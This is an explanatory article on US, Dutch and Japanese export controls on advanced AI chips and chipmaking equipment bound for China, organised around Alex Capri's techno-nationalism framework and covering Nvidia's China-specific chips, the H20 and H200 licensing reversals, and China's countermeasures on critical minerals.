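# Alex Capri on US export controls on advanced AI chips

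## Who Alex Capri is and what the US chip controls do

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the machines that make them. The restrictions are export controls, rules that forbid selling a product or technology abroad without a government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Alex Capri, a former trade consultant who teaches in Singapore, sees them as an example of techno-nationalism, Capri's term for governments treating national technological strength as the basis of security, economic power and social stability.

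Training a large AI model takes an enormous number of simple calculations, most of which can run at the same time, and AI chips are processors built for this work. The US company Nvidia designs the best-known ones. One chip is far too slow to train a leading model, so developers link thousands of them in data centres, where how fast the chips exchange data matters as well as how fast each one calculates. The total calculating capacity available for training and running models is called compute. Governments can restrict compute more easily than ideas or data because it depends on physical goods from few suppliers. Some steps in making those goods are chokepoints, meaning that so few firms can perform them that their governments can cut others off.

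### Capri and the six elements of techno-nationalism

Capri came to the subject through customs and trade work. Capri was a partner at the accounting firm KPMG from 2007 to 2012 and led its international trade and customs practice in Asia Pacific from Hong Kong, according to the Hinrich Foundation's profile *Alex Capri*. Capri is a research fellow at the foundation, which publishes trade research, and writes for it on trade and technology. Capri also lectures at the National University of Singapore's business school and its Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy. Capri's 544-page book *TECHNO-Nationalism* (Wiley, 2024) sets out the whole argument.

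The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, recorded a podcast with Capri on 18 April 2025. In ITIF's *Decoding the Techno-Economic Power Struggle, With Alex Capri*, Capri divided techno-nationalism into six elements:

1. Supply chain weaponization: governments use export controls, sanctions, scrutiny of outbound investment and blocks on strategic acquisitions.
2. De-risking, or outright decoupling, of strategic supply chains.
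3. Reshoring and nearshoring, which bring production home or closer to home.
4. Innovation mercantilism: governments fund large-scale innovation in strategic industries.
5. Tech diplomacy: governments recruit other governments to shared technology policies.
6. A hybrid cold war, in which cyber intrusions, theft and disinformation go on while companies keep trading.

The chip rules are a form of supply chain weaponization. Capri described decoupling as the direct result of weaponization, and reshoring as a result of weaponization and decoupling together. A company that can lose a supplier by government order looks for another one, and its government would prefer the replacement to be nearby. Subsidies and alliances are further responses, while the hybrid cold war is more the setting for these changes than a result of them.

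The causal order is looser than the list suggests. In the same conversation, Capri said that China had practised "preemptive decoupling" for decades by protecting its own industries and demanding technology from Western investors. On that account, some decoupling came well before the American chip rules and helped to provoke them. Tech diplomacy doesn't always come last either. In *Techno-Nationalism*, a podcast from the European trade think tank ECIPE, Capri said that no single country can ring-fence the whole semiconductor supply chain. If so, alliances are partly a precondition for the controls to work. The six elements are best read as a way of sorting policies. Predicting whether a particular control will succeed requires looking at Capri's more specific claims.

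Capri told ITIF to expect world trade to form three layers. The top layer holds strategic goods, such as semiconductors, AI and quantum technology, whose supply chains he expects to keep splitting into an American and a Chinese system. The middle layer is a "gray zone" of thousands of dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses. Companies trade these in large volumes, but a new entry on a US blacklist or a crisis in the Taiwan Strait could stop a given trade overnight. The bottom layer holds food, drink, cheap electronics and other goods whose origin and destination worry hardly anyone. Capri offered this as a way the United States and China might coexist, but said nobody knows whether they can.

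AI chips are a clear case of goods that moved up. Until 2022, Nvidia sold its best ones in China. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis of the October 2022 rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites an estimate that Nvidia had 95 percent of AI chip sales there.

### Before October 2022

Capri wrote about chip controls well before the AI rules existed. In *Techno-nationalism via semiconductors*, Capri (2021) observed that Chinese technology companies had already stockpiled advanced chips for fear of new US controls, worsening that year's chip shortage.

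Controls at the time mostly targeted named companies. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations to which exporters may not send listed goods without a licence, and the first Trump administration added the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei to it. Listed organisations can evade these controls by buying through intermediaries that are not on the list. CSIS gives the example of China's National University of Defense Technology. The Obama administration stopped Intel from selling it high-end processors in 2015, but the university bought the same processors through shell companies and kept building leading supercomputers with them.

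In August 2022 the Commerce Department sent letters to Nvidia and its American rival AMD, barring them from selling their high-end AI chips to China without a licence. Nvidia disclosed that this put about $400 million in quarterly sales at risk (Fortune, 2023). The letters applied only to these two companies and were not a general rule, and observers spent September guessing what the administration intended.

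Capri's article *CHIPS on the table*, published by the Hinrich Foundation on 16 August 2022, is about the new US law subsidising domestic chip factories, but it also touches on export licences. Washington had recently widened its licensing of chip technology from processes of 10 nanometres and below to those of 14 (the smaller the number, the more advanced the process), and was considering going as far as 28. Capri expected such steps to derail Beijing's chip plans in the near to medium term, but also to cause "collateral damage" to companies that made older chips in China for Chinese customers. Capri makes both points again in later work.

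No comment by Capri from October 2022 has been found. Capri's fullest early statement on the AI chip rules is an August 2023 paper, *AI arms race shakes tech, trade, and truth*. The Hinrich Foundation's summary of the paper starts in August 2022, "as the US banned Chinese companies from acquiring advanced AI chips", then turns to the chips that Nvidia designed to fall just under Washington's threshold. This combines two events. The letters came in August, but BIS did not publish the general threshold, which applied to every chip designer, until October. The wording is the foundation's, so Capri may not have combined the events in the paper.

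### The rules of 7 October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) replaced guesswork with a package whose parts depend on one another.

The first part of the US rule requires a licence to sell China any chip above set levels of both calculating speed and data-exchange speed. Officials told sellers to expect a "presumption of denial", and CSIS calls the requirement a ban in practice. The data-exchange condition kept the rule aimed at data-centre chips, so powerful processors for game consoles could still be sold. The rule no longer tries to distinguish military buyers from civilian ones and covers every buyer operating in China, including American companies with data centres there. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) judged that the licence requirement would largely deprive China of the computing power it needs to train AI at scale.

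In September, when only the letters were known, critics pointed out a flaw in banning chips alone. Chinese chip designers had struggled because customers preferred Nvidia. Without Nvidia, those customers would have to buy Chinese chips, which would give the local designers the revenue and scale they had lacked. CSIS accepted this reasoning and argued that the rest of the October package addressed the problem.

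The controls rely heavily on the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export law to goods made abroad with American technology. Export controls ordinarily apply only to goods that leave the United States or contain American parts. BIS had used the rule in 2020 to stop foreign factories from making chips for Huawei. The rule reaches widely because no advanced chip factory runs without American equipment, and nearly all designers of advanced chips use American design software. So when a Chinese company sends the design of a high-end AI chip to a factory in, say, Taiwan, the finished chip falls under US law even though neither company is American. A factory that took the order anyway would risk losing its supply of American machines. For about 28 Chinese organisations already on US lists, the restriction covered chips of every kind.

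The rules also restricted equipment for making chips inside China. CSIS puts the limits at roughly 16 nanometres and below for logic chips, which do the calculating, 18 nanometres and below for short-term memory, and 128 layers and above for long-term storage chips. Factories already working at those levels lost access to older and more general American tools as well. SMIC, China's leading manufacturer of logic chips, had begun mass production at 14 nanometres only that year, eight years after Intel. A further restriction covered American components for Chinese companies trying to build their own chipmaking machines.

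The last limit applies to "US persons", a legal category that includes American citizens, permanent residents and companies. They need a licence to support the development or production of chips at certain Chinese factories. This matters because chipmaking machines need constant attention from the supplier's engineers, and a factory that loses those engineers may have to slow down even if it keeps the machines. In the ECIPE podcast, Capri counted "human capital" among the things that governments now weaponize, along with goods and data.

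The controls took effect in stages, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement. The limits on equipment began immediately, those on US persons on 12 October, and those on AI chips on 21 October.

CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* describes the stated aim as restricting China's ability to obtain high-end chips with potential military applications, to develop and maintain supercomputers, and to manufacture advanced chips. The official case was military, but the rules deliberately fall on commercial companies because Chinese policy sets out to make the best civilian technology available to the armed forces. Older US policy had tried to keep China about two generations of chip technology behind. According to the CSIS analysis, the new rules went further and sought to push Chinese chipmaking below the level it had already reached. The analysis called this "strangling with an intent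 to kill", though no official adopted the phrase. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) also lists preserving the American lead in chips and AI among the purposes of the controls since 2018. Capri calls this mixture of security and economic advantage techno-nationalism.

Even the CSIS analysis, which described the package as formidable, identified a weakness. Chinese companies had expected controls on equipment and were buying machines far faster than demand for chips could explain. Capri had described the same behaviour with chips a year earlier. Such controls take months to write, which gives their targets time to stock up.

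### The updates of 2023 and 2024 and the worldwide rule of 2025

BIS revised the rules on 17 October 2023. Nvidia had legally designed chips for China that stayed under the limit on data exchange, and BIS believed they could train AI models nearly as well as the banned ones. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, BIS therefore dropped that limit and judged chips mainly by their total performance and performance density (roughly, performance per unit area of silicon). The update also tightened the equipment rules and added companies to the Entity List.

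BIS issued the next large package of controls in December 2024. It restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to all of China. Designers place stacks of this memory beside AI processors, which sit idle if data reaches them too slowly. BIS also extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment from third countries and added 140 Chinese organisations to the Entity List. According to the Congressional Research Service, the changes also brought South Korean companies operating in China under the controls.

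Earlier rules had dealt mainly with goods bound for China. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, applied worldwide and sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 partners could buy advanced chips without a licence. Most other countries faced a ceiling on the total compute each company could send them, with easier terms for data centres that BIS had approved in advance. China, Russia and North Korea, among others, faced a presumption of denial. The rule was meant to stop Chinese companies from getting compute through third countries by buying chips there or renting them over the internet. It also restricted exports of the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of the most advanced closed American models.

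A month later, Capri (2025) told the US-ASEAN Business Council in *Alex Capri Interview* that "middle-tier" economies such as Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam were now subject to export controls and would want above all to avoid choosing between Washington and Beijing. He did not mention the Diffusion Rule there, but its ceilings would have affected countries like these.

The ceilings never came into force because the second Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply with it. Policy loosened in December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200, a more powerful chip than the rules had allowed (The Wire China, 2026). It tightened again in November 2026, when Washington moved to require licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil (CNA, *Singapore assessing impact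 of new US chip export controls*, 2026).

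## Nvidia's chips for the Chinese market

In August 2023, ten months after the first AI chip rules, Nvidia was still legally selling Chinese companies chips that could train large AI models. In its summary of Capri's paper from that month, the Hinrich Foundation wrote that Nvidia "cleverly circumvented" the controls with two chips that performed slightly below Washington's threshold. The foundation drew two dilemmas from the case: how to restrict China's access to advanced AI without excessive collateral damage to local businesses and multinationals, and how to de-risk AI supply chains without decoupling completely.

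The summary doesn't name the chips, but the description fits the A800 and the H800. "Slightly below" understates their performance, because both exceeded the threshold for calculation speed and only the speed of their connections to other chips was below the threshold.

### Why some chips needed a licence and others didn't

The October 2022 rule covered only chips that were fast at both calculating and exchanging data. The first test used the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it worked on, with a limit of 4,800. BIS now calls this score total processing performance. Chips can usually do about twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so the score is roughly the same whichever format the designer quotes. The second test was whether the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

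According to Nvidia's specifications, the A100, released in 2020, does 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its score is therefore 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the limit, and its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so it met both tests. The A800 had the same score, but its links ran at 400 gigabytes per second, so Nvidia could sell it without a licence. Nvidia could also legally sell the H800, a similar version of the newer H100, although it scored 989 × 16 = 15,824, more than three times the limit.

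*DeepSeek* (Allen, 2025), testimony to the House Science Committee by the director of CSIS's AI centre, explained how Nvidia made a new chip for China faster than US officials expected. They had assumed it would take several years, and that Chinese customers would meanwhile fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017. But Nvidia builds spare parts into every chip, along with fuses for switching off any that are defective. It took finished A100s and blew fuses to slow their links without reducing their calculating speed.

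According to Allen, former officials said the problem was clear inside the government by December 2022, yet BIS didn't act until October 2023. Nvidia disclosed sales to China of more than $9 billion across all products in the year to 31 October 2023, so the A800 and H800 account for only part of that figure. The sales still show how hard the first of the foundation's dilemmas is. For a year, Nvidia avoided much of the collateral damage because the rule allowed it to sell these chips to China.

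The October 2023 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the link test. It put a chip under the strictest controls if it scored 4,800 or more, or if it scored at least 1,600 and had a performance density (the score divided by the area in square millimetres) of at least 5.92. BIS added the density test so that buyers couldn't get round the limit by combining many small chips.

A lower tier covered data-centre chips that scored from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6, and chips that scored 1,600 or more with a density of at least 3.2. Exporters could send some of these to China after notifying BIS and waiting 25 days for objections.

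The A800 and H800 were now well over the limits. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, does 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of 2,368, which is 32 points under the lower tier's first limit. The tier's other test, written to stop small, dense chips, would have covered the H20 at a density of 3.2. The H20's density is only about 2.9 because it calculates slowly for its size, using the same 814-square-millimetre piece of silicon as the H100.

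The table applies both sets of tests to Nvidia's published specifications. It includes the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory.

| Chip | Total processing performance | Performance density | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (TB/s) | Within 2022 controls | Within 2023 controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2.0 | No | Yes |
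| H100 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | 3.35 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 400 | 3.35 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4.0 | No | No |
| H200 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | 4.8 | Yes | Yes |

The export rules no longer restricted link speed, so Nvidia could give the H20 the full 900 gigabytes per second. The rules had never restricted memory speed, and the H20's memory was faster than the H100's.

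### The H20 ban and its reversal

Memory speed matters most for inference, running a model after it has been trained. To produce each new piece of text, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, and it often spends more time waiting for them than calculating. The H20's memory is about 19 percent faster than the H100's. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank that wanted the H20 banned, estimates that the chip is about 20 percent faster at inference, which fits the difference in memory speed.

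Training is another matter. Tom's Hardware puts the H100 at 3.3 to 6.69 times the speed of the H20, depending on the number format.

When BIS wrote the 2022 and 2023 rules, inference had little to do with building leading models. The Institute for Progress argued that this had changed by early 2025, because developers use inference to generate training data and to run reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. The institute also said that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million H20s for more than $16 billion.

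The institute also made a legal argument. BIS forbids exporters to supply chips, even less powerful ones, for a Chinese "supercomputer", which it defines partly by total computing capacity. The institute estimated that a data centre would cross that threshold at about 2,700 H20s, so the buyers would have needed some 500 separate data centres to stay within the law. In a letter to the Commerce Department, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) put the threshold at roughly 4,550 chips, which would still have required more than 280 data centres.

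In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, citing the risk that the chip could be used in supercomputers. In July it let the sales resume.

### Capri on Jensen Huang and the White House

Capri wrote about the reversal in an August 2025 essay for The Straits Times, which the NUS Business School republished. He wrote that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had become an "unofficial go-between" for Washington and Beijing and had helped persuade the administration to lift the restrictions. Capri thought China's clampdown on critical mineral exports had probably made Huang more persuasive.

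Capri reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the decision as a way to sell China enough American technology to make its developers "reliant on US technological infrastructure". Lutnick believed China would then give up trying to design and make its own chips. Capri wrote that these remarks "elicited incredulity", and he suggested that lobbying, possibly involving Huang, might have been behind the decision.

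Capri saw three changes in how Washington worked. First, the White House was drawing the largest technology companies into its security and foreign policy. It wanted other countries to adopt American technology stacks, the layers of a computing system that include chips, data centres, cloud services and software. Second, a few chief executives had direct access to the White House, which produced ad hoc deals and risked sidelining the officials who normally make policy. He expected companies to hedge against the resulting "policy whiplash" and supply chains to fragment further. Third, Beijing had learned to use American corporate interests and lobbying for its own ends.

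Capri based his central warning on the second of these changes. Nvidia is a business, he wrote, and what suits Nvidia and China could be bad for American security. He called this a grey area but was troubled that elite corporate access seemed to be displacing "bureaucratic due diligence and democratic oversight".

Huang lobbied over the H20 and the policy changed, which suggests that his lobbying had some effect. But the administration was also negotiating with China over trade, and Wccftech reported that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had hinted that the H20 reprieve was part of those negotiations. Huang may have persuaded officials to do something they already wanted to do for other reasons. Capri allows for both influences and doesn't estimate how much each contributed.

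Capri's essay attributes two technical claims about the H20 to "industry insiders" and "some analysts", and the claims are mostly correct. The first is that the H20 has more memory bandwidth than Chinese chips. Wccftech lists Huawei's Ascend 910C at up to 3.2 terabytes per second, compared with the H20's 4.0. The second is that the H20 outperforms the H100 at inference. The Institute for Progress says the same, but the result depends on the workload, and the H100 is much faster when calculation is the bottleneck.

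Capri was right to limit the comparison with Chinese chips to memory. Huawei's Ascend 910C reportedly does 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second, more than five times as many as the H20. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House China committee, exaggerated when he wrote that the H20 "significantly outperforms anything" Huawei can currently produce.

Capri's broader claim, that access to Nvidia's chips would help Beijing build its own chip industry, is harder to assess. More compute would help Chinese companies develop AI. But whenever ByteDance buys an H20, Huawei may lose a sale, and Capri doesn't address this objection.

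### Do the controls cost Nvidia sales and help Huawei?

ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* argues against banning the H20. Nvidia had reported a $5.5 billion hit from the April decision. ITIF argues that American chip companies need worldwide sales to pay for the next generation of products, and that a ban drives Chinese customers to Huawei. It also thought it unfair to change the rules after Nvidia had designed a product to comply with them. It says "it's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish", and would rather restrict the machines that make chips.

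Part of this argument rests on ITIF's mistaken claim that the H20's specifications are comparable to the H100's. The two chips have comparable memory, but the H20's score for calculation is less than a sixth of the H100's.

The best reply to the claim about lost revenue is that Nvidia couldn't make enough chips to meet demand. The Institute for Progress pointed out that Nvidia's suppliers could use the capacity set aside for H20s to make better chips for American and allied buyers. American Compass, another US think tank, made the same argument and noted that Nvidia had repeatedly called itself "sold out". American Compass named advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the main bottlenecks.

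The $5.5 billion loss is still real. Nvidia can't simply turn finished H20s into something else, so a sudden ban is expensive even for a company with more orders than it can fill. Over a year or two, though, sales to other buyers can replace much of the lost Chinese revenue. If the AI boom ended and Nvidia had chips to spare, ITIF's argument would be much stronger.

A ban on Nvidia's chips increases demand for Huawei's, but this helps Huawei only if it can make more of them. The Institute for Progress estimated that Huawei had enough stockpiled parts for about a million 910Cs, after which it might run short. But Allen told Congress that SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, expected to produce 50,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025. That would be enough for millions of 910Cs a year if SMIC made nothing else, though Huawei also needs the capacity for phones and other products.

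In House testimony in January 2026, FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, still described China's inability to make advanced chips at scale as its main constraint in AI. A protected home market becomes more valuable to Huawei as China gets better at making these chips at scale.

Lutnick's reliance argument is stronger than Capri's account suggests, because software could plausibly keep Chinese developers reliant on Nvidia. Developers write AI programs for Nvidia's chips using its CUDA software, and Huawei has a less mature rival called CANN. Allen said that customers couldn't fully use many of the Huawei chips they had already bought because compatible software was lacking, and that a company like DeepSeek would probably need several years to move everything from CUDA to CANN. Chinese developers have less reason to start switching to CANN if they keep buying Nvidia's chips.

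But slowing China's switch to its own chips achieves much less than getting it to give up on making them. ITIF itself says that China wants to make at least 70 percent of the semiconductors it needs by the end of the decade, and that it set up a $47.5 billion fund for the industry in 2024. Beijing can let its companies buy Nvidia's chips for now and keep funding Huawei's development.

### The H200 rule of January 2026

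The H200 sales that Trump announced in December 2025 came with a 25 percent fee to the US government, and the offer also covered a comparable AMD chip, according to JD Supra.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. BIS still requires a licence, but it now considers applications case by case instead of presuming denial. Eligible chips must score below 21,000 and have memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well below both limits, with a score of 15,824 and a memory speed of 4,800 gigabytes per second. Its score is more than three times that of the A100, which Washington judged too powerful for China in 2022.

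BIS attached several conditions:

- The exporter must certify that sales to China won't delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips for American users.
- Total shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from the shipments before they leave.
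- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use.

With the first condition, BIS largely accepted the critics' point about scarce supply. If officials apply that condition strictly while Nvidia has a backlog, few H200s could qualify. BIS also began to consider memory speed, as the Institute for Progress had proposed, but in a rule that allowed more chips to be exported.

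Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the sales in a bureau statement, saying they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Lutnick had made a similar argument the previous summer. The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026) reported that Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told a hearing that the administration had used export controls as "a bargaining chip in tariff negotiations with China".

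Chinese buyers can still refuse chips that the US has licensed for export. Roy (2026) noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that Sacks was already describing China as "rejecting" the H200 and outfoxing the American strategy. This is a problem for the reliance argument. American officials had said openly that they wanted to make China dependent, which gave Beijing a good reason to refuse.

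Capri's next essay on the AI rivalry, *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, came out in February. In it, Capri (2026) accused Washington of using "deal-making" and strong-arm tactics to spread American technology stacks and crowd out China. The essay is mainly about AI safety and doesn't discuss Nvidia or the H200.

### Congress investigates Nvidia's influence

In November 2026, Congress began asking whether Nvidia had influenced an export control investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. Megaspeed had bought Nvidia's chips, and US officials suspected it of diverting them to China.

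AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026) reports that Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025 and inspected the company's site in June. In August, according to a Commerce official, Nvidia contacted the investigators directly and asked to meet one of them, telling them that Kessler had said it could.

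Meeks and a fellow Democrat, Sydney Kamlager-Dove, wrote to Lutnick on 19 November to ask whether the department had let a company with financial and personal links to the administration "interfere with enforcement activity". BIS replied that it conducts all enforcement "strictly by the book". Nvidia said it consults officials to answer their questions and ask for guidance.

Capri had warned about this sort of access, and Nvidia approached the investigators in the same month that the essay appeared. Companies under scrutiny often talk to regulators, and it is not known whether Nvidia's approach affected the investigation. The case later moved to the Justice Department. As of 1 December, no charges or court filings were public, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

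Huang, who had resigned as chief executive in November, answered questions from two House committees behind closed doors for 11 hours on 1 December. Gioino (2026) compared Huang's prepared statement with lawmakers' accounts of the interview in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*. Huang began by saying that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. By the end, according to Meeks, he agreed under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China, though Meeks didn't say in his statement that they went through Megaspeed. The Republican majority said Huang couldn't recall or didn't know what checks Nvidia had made on Megaspeed.

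Lawmakers also questioned the government's conduct. BIS can use an "is informed" letter to tell a company that it needs a licence to ship to a particular customer. Nvidia says that it never received one about Megaspeed and that it voluntarily stopped selling to the company in June 2025. If that's right, the failure may have had as much to do with slow enforcement as with Nvidia's influence. After the interview, Meeks asked why the administration hadn't told Nvidia about its concerns. Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, ordered the Commerce Department to preserve its records and asked for a list of every "is informed" letter since January 2025.

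Congress was already considering new chip controls before these inquiries. The Information's *Nvidia's Next Headache* reported that White House officials had given congressional staff comments on draft measures in late October. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia scrutiny shifts US debate toward tighter chip controls* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics said in an interview published on 3 December that the scrutiny of Nvidia had made tighter restrictions more likely.

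## Dutch and Japanese controls and China's countermeasures

The restrictions now before Congress cover chipmaking machines as well as chips, and many of the most important machines are Dutch or Japanese. A chip factory coats a silicon disc, called a wafer, with a light-sensitive film. It prints a circuit pattern on the film with a lithography machine, develops the film like a photograph, and etches the pattern into the layer below. It repeats this cycle dozens of times.

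American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research are strong in etching and adding new layers. The Dutch company ASML dominates lithography, with Nikon of Japan a distant second in the more advanced machines. Tokyo Electron, also Japanese, makes most of the equipment that applies and develops the film, and competes with the Americans in etching.

If Washington had acted alone in October 2022, Chinese factories could have turned to Dutch and Japanese suppliers. An analysis on JD Supra argued that the American rules might set China's chip industry back by a decade. If Dutch and Japanese companies had invested to fill the gap, China might have recovered within a couple of years.

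### What a factory can make without the newest machines

Only ASML makes machines that print with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, according to Fortune (2023), and the Dutch government has barred it from selling them to China since 2019. Chinese factories rely on older machines that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The best of these, immersion machines, hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image.

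The narrowest line a machine can print is roughly k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture. The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k depends on the manufacturing process but can't fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. An immersion machine uses 193-nanometre light and has a numerical aperture of 1.35, which in practice gives lines of about 38 nanometres. A standard EUV machine uses 13.5-nanometre light with a numerical aperture of 0.33 and prints lines of about 13 nanometres.

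Names such as "7-nanometre" label generations of chips and don't correspond to these widths. The finest wires on the first 7-nanometre chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors, were about 20 nanometres wide. That is too fine for one DUV exposure, so TSMC split the pattern across several. China's SMIC does the same. Each extra exposure takes machine time and has to line up with the others almost perfectly, so costs rise and more chips fail. TSMC adopted EUV for its 5-nanometre generation in 2020. A Chinese factory can keep adding DUV exposures instead, but this gets more expensive and less reliable with every generation.

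### How the allies joined the controls

According to the Hinrich Foundation's summary of Capri's August 2023 paper, the United States depends on a "fragile international coalition" that China might find ways to break. Washington had won over the Dutch and Japanese governments about seven months earlier, in late January, according to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, but some officials preferred to call the result an "understanding" because they still had details to settle.

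The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, announced new licensing requirements in March. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July, and the Dutch rule, which covered ASML's more advanced immersion machines, took effect in September. Chinese companies used the delay and the gaps in the rules to buy what they still could. In the first half of 2024 they accounted for almost half of ASML's machine sales by value.

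Washington kept pushing for tighter controls. In October 2023 it unilaterally restricted two older immersion models, the 1970i and 1980i, on the legal basis that they contained American parts. The Dutch government brought both models under its own licensing in September 2024, and China's commerce ministry said it was "dissatisfied", the South China Morning Post reported. The Biden administration had also urged the Dutch to stop companies from servicing machines they had already sold to China, according to Fortune (2024).

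In June 2025 Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that other countries must not undermine American controls by "backfilling", or selling China what American companies no longer can. He threatened unilateral action if countries including the Netherlands and Japan didn't comply (van Gerven, 2025, *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs*).

Until then, the coalition had held together better than the foundation's summary implied. Neither the Netherlands nor Japan had left, and the Dutch had tightened their rules more than once. But Washington wanted stricter controls than its allies had accepted.

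In April 2025, two months before Kessler's threat, Capri told ITIF that he had not been prepared for the second Trump administration to abandon work with historic allies on technology security. He called it "a big mistake" not to work with them more closely, though he was talking about bringing strategic manufacturing back to the United States, not chip controls in particular. He also said that the country would need partners to achieve many of its techno-nationalist aims, and that tech diplomacy was breaking down.

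### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in April 2026, would write Kessler's threat into law. It would ban sales of immersion DUV machines anywhere in China and name five Chinese chipmakers, including SMIC and Huawei, as restricted. Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent rules, after which Washington would apply its own to their companies through the foreign direct product rule, according to Tom's Hardware. The Dutch currently restrict only some sales of these machines, as van Gerven (2026) noted in *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*.

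Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to add the bill to the annual defence package. By then, negotiators had replaced a ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement to get American permission. Congress had not passed the package as of 5 December.

The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" and announced a direct appeal to Congress. The EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, said that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed", according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) in People's Daily Online, a Chinese state outlet with an obvious interest in the dispute.

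The Dutch objection is partly about money, but at least as much about who decides Dutch export policy. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. ASML could probably bear the loss. Quell (2026) reported in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* that the company expects about 20 percent of this year's sales to come from China, and that its third-quarter sales reached a quarterly record of €11.7 billion.

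Supporters of the bill can point to the 1970i and 1980i lithography machines, which Washington restricted unilaterally before the Dutch followed within a year. Negotiation alone had left Chinese factories plenty of time to stock up. But CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* points out that the Netherlands and Japan would both need to do demanding legislative work at home before they could join a new set of DUV controls. A 150-day deadline could expire before they finished, even if they were willing.

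American pressure has so far worked on governments that already accepted part of the American case. It is much less certain to work for a complete ban on immersion machines, which the United States would still need Dutch and Japanese cooperation to enforce. Cooperation has nevertheless continued. In June 2026, the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip and AI supply chains, during the same ministerial visit to Washington on which it lobbied against the bill. Capri's worry about Washington's treatment of its allies looks better founded than the earlier worry about Beijing splitting them.

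### China's controls on gallium, germanium and rare earths

China has its own chokepoints. In July 2023, within days of the Dutch publishing their rule, Beijing announced that it would require licences to export gallium and germanium. China produces nearly all the world's newly refined gallium, which manufacturers use in radar and communications chips. They use germanium in fibre optics and infrared equipment. CSIS's *Beyond Rare Earths* says observers broadly saw the step as retaliation for the American, Dutch and Japanese controls, and calls it "cautious but calculated" because it stopped short of a ban.

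China banned sales of several materials to the United States on 3 December 2024, a day after BIS issued that month's package of controls. The ban covered gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, and China cited their military uses, according to CSIS's *China Imposes Its Most Stringent Critical Minerals Export Restrictions Yet*. The ban didn't apply to Dutch and Japanese buyers, but they still needed licences for gallium and germanium. Beijing suspended the ban for a year in November 2025 under a trade truce but kept the licensing system.

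Rare earths gave China much more leverage. These are 17 metals, some essential for the powerful magnets in cars, missiles and industrial machinery, and China does most of the world's refining. In April 2025 Beijing responded to President Trump's tariffs by requiring export licences for seven of the metals and for magnets that contain them. Exports slumped while applicants waited for licences, and some carmakers had to stop production. In October China announced its own version of the foreign direct product rule, which covered goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths. It suspended that rule under the same truce.

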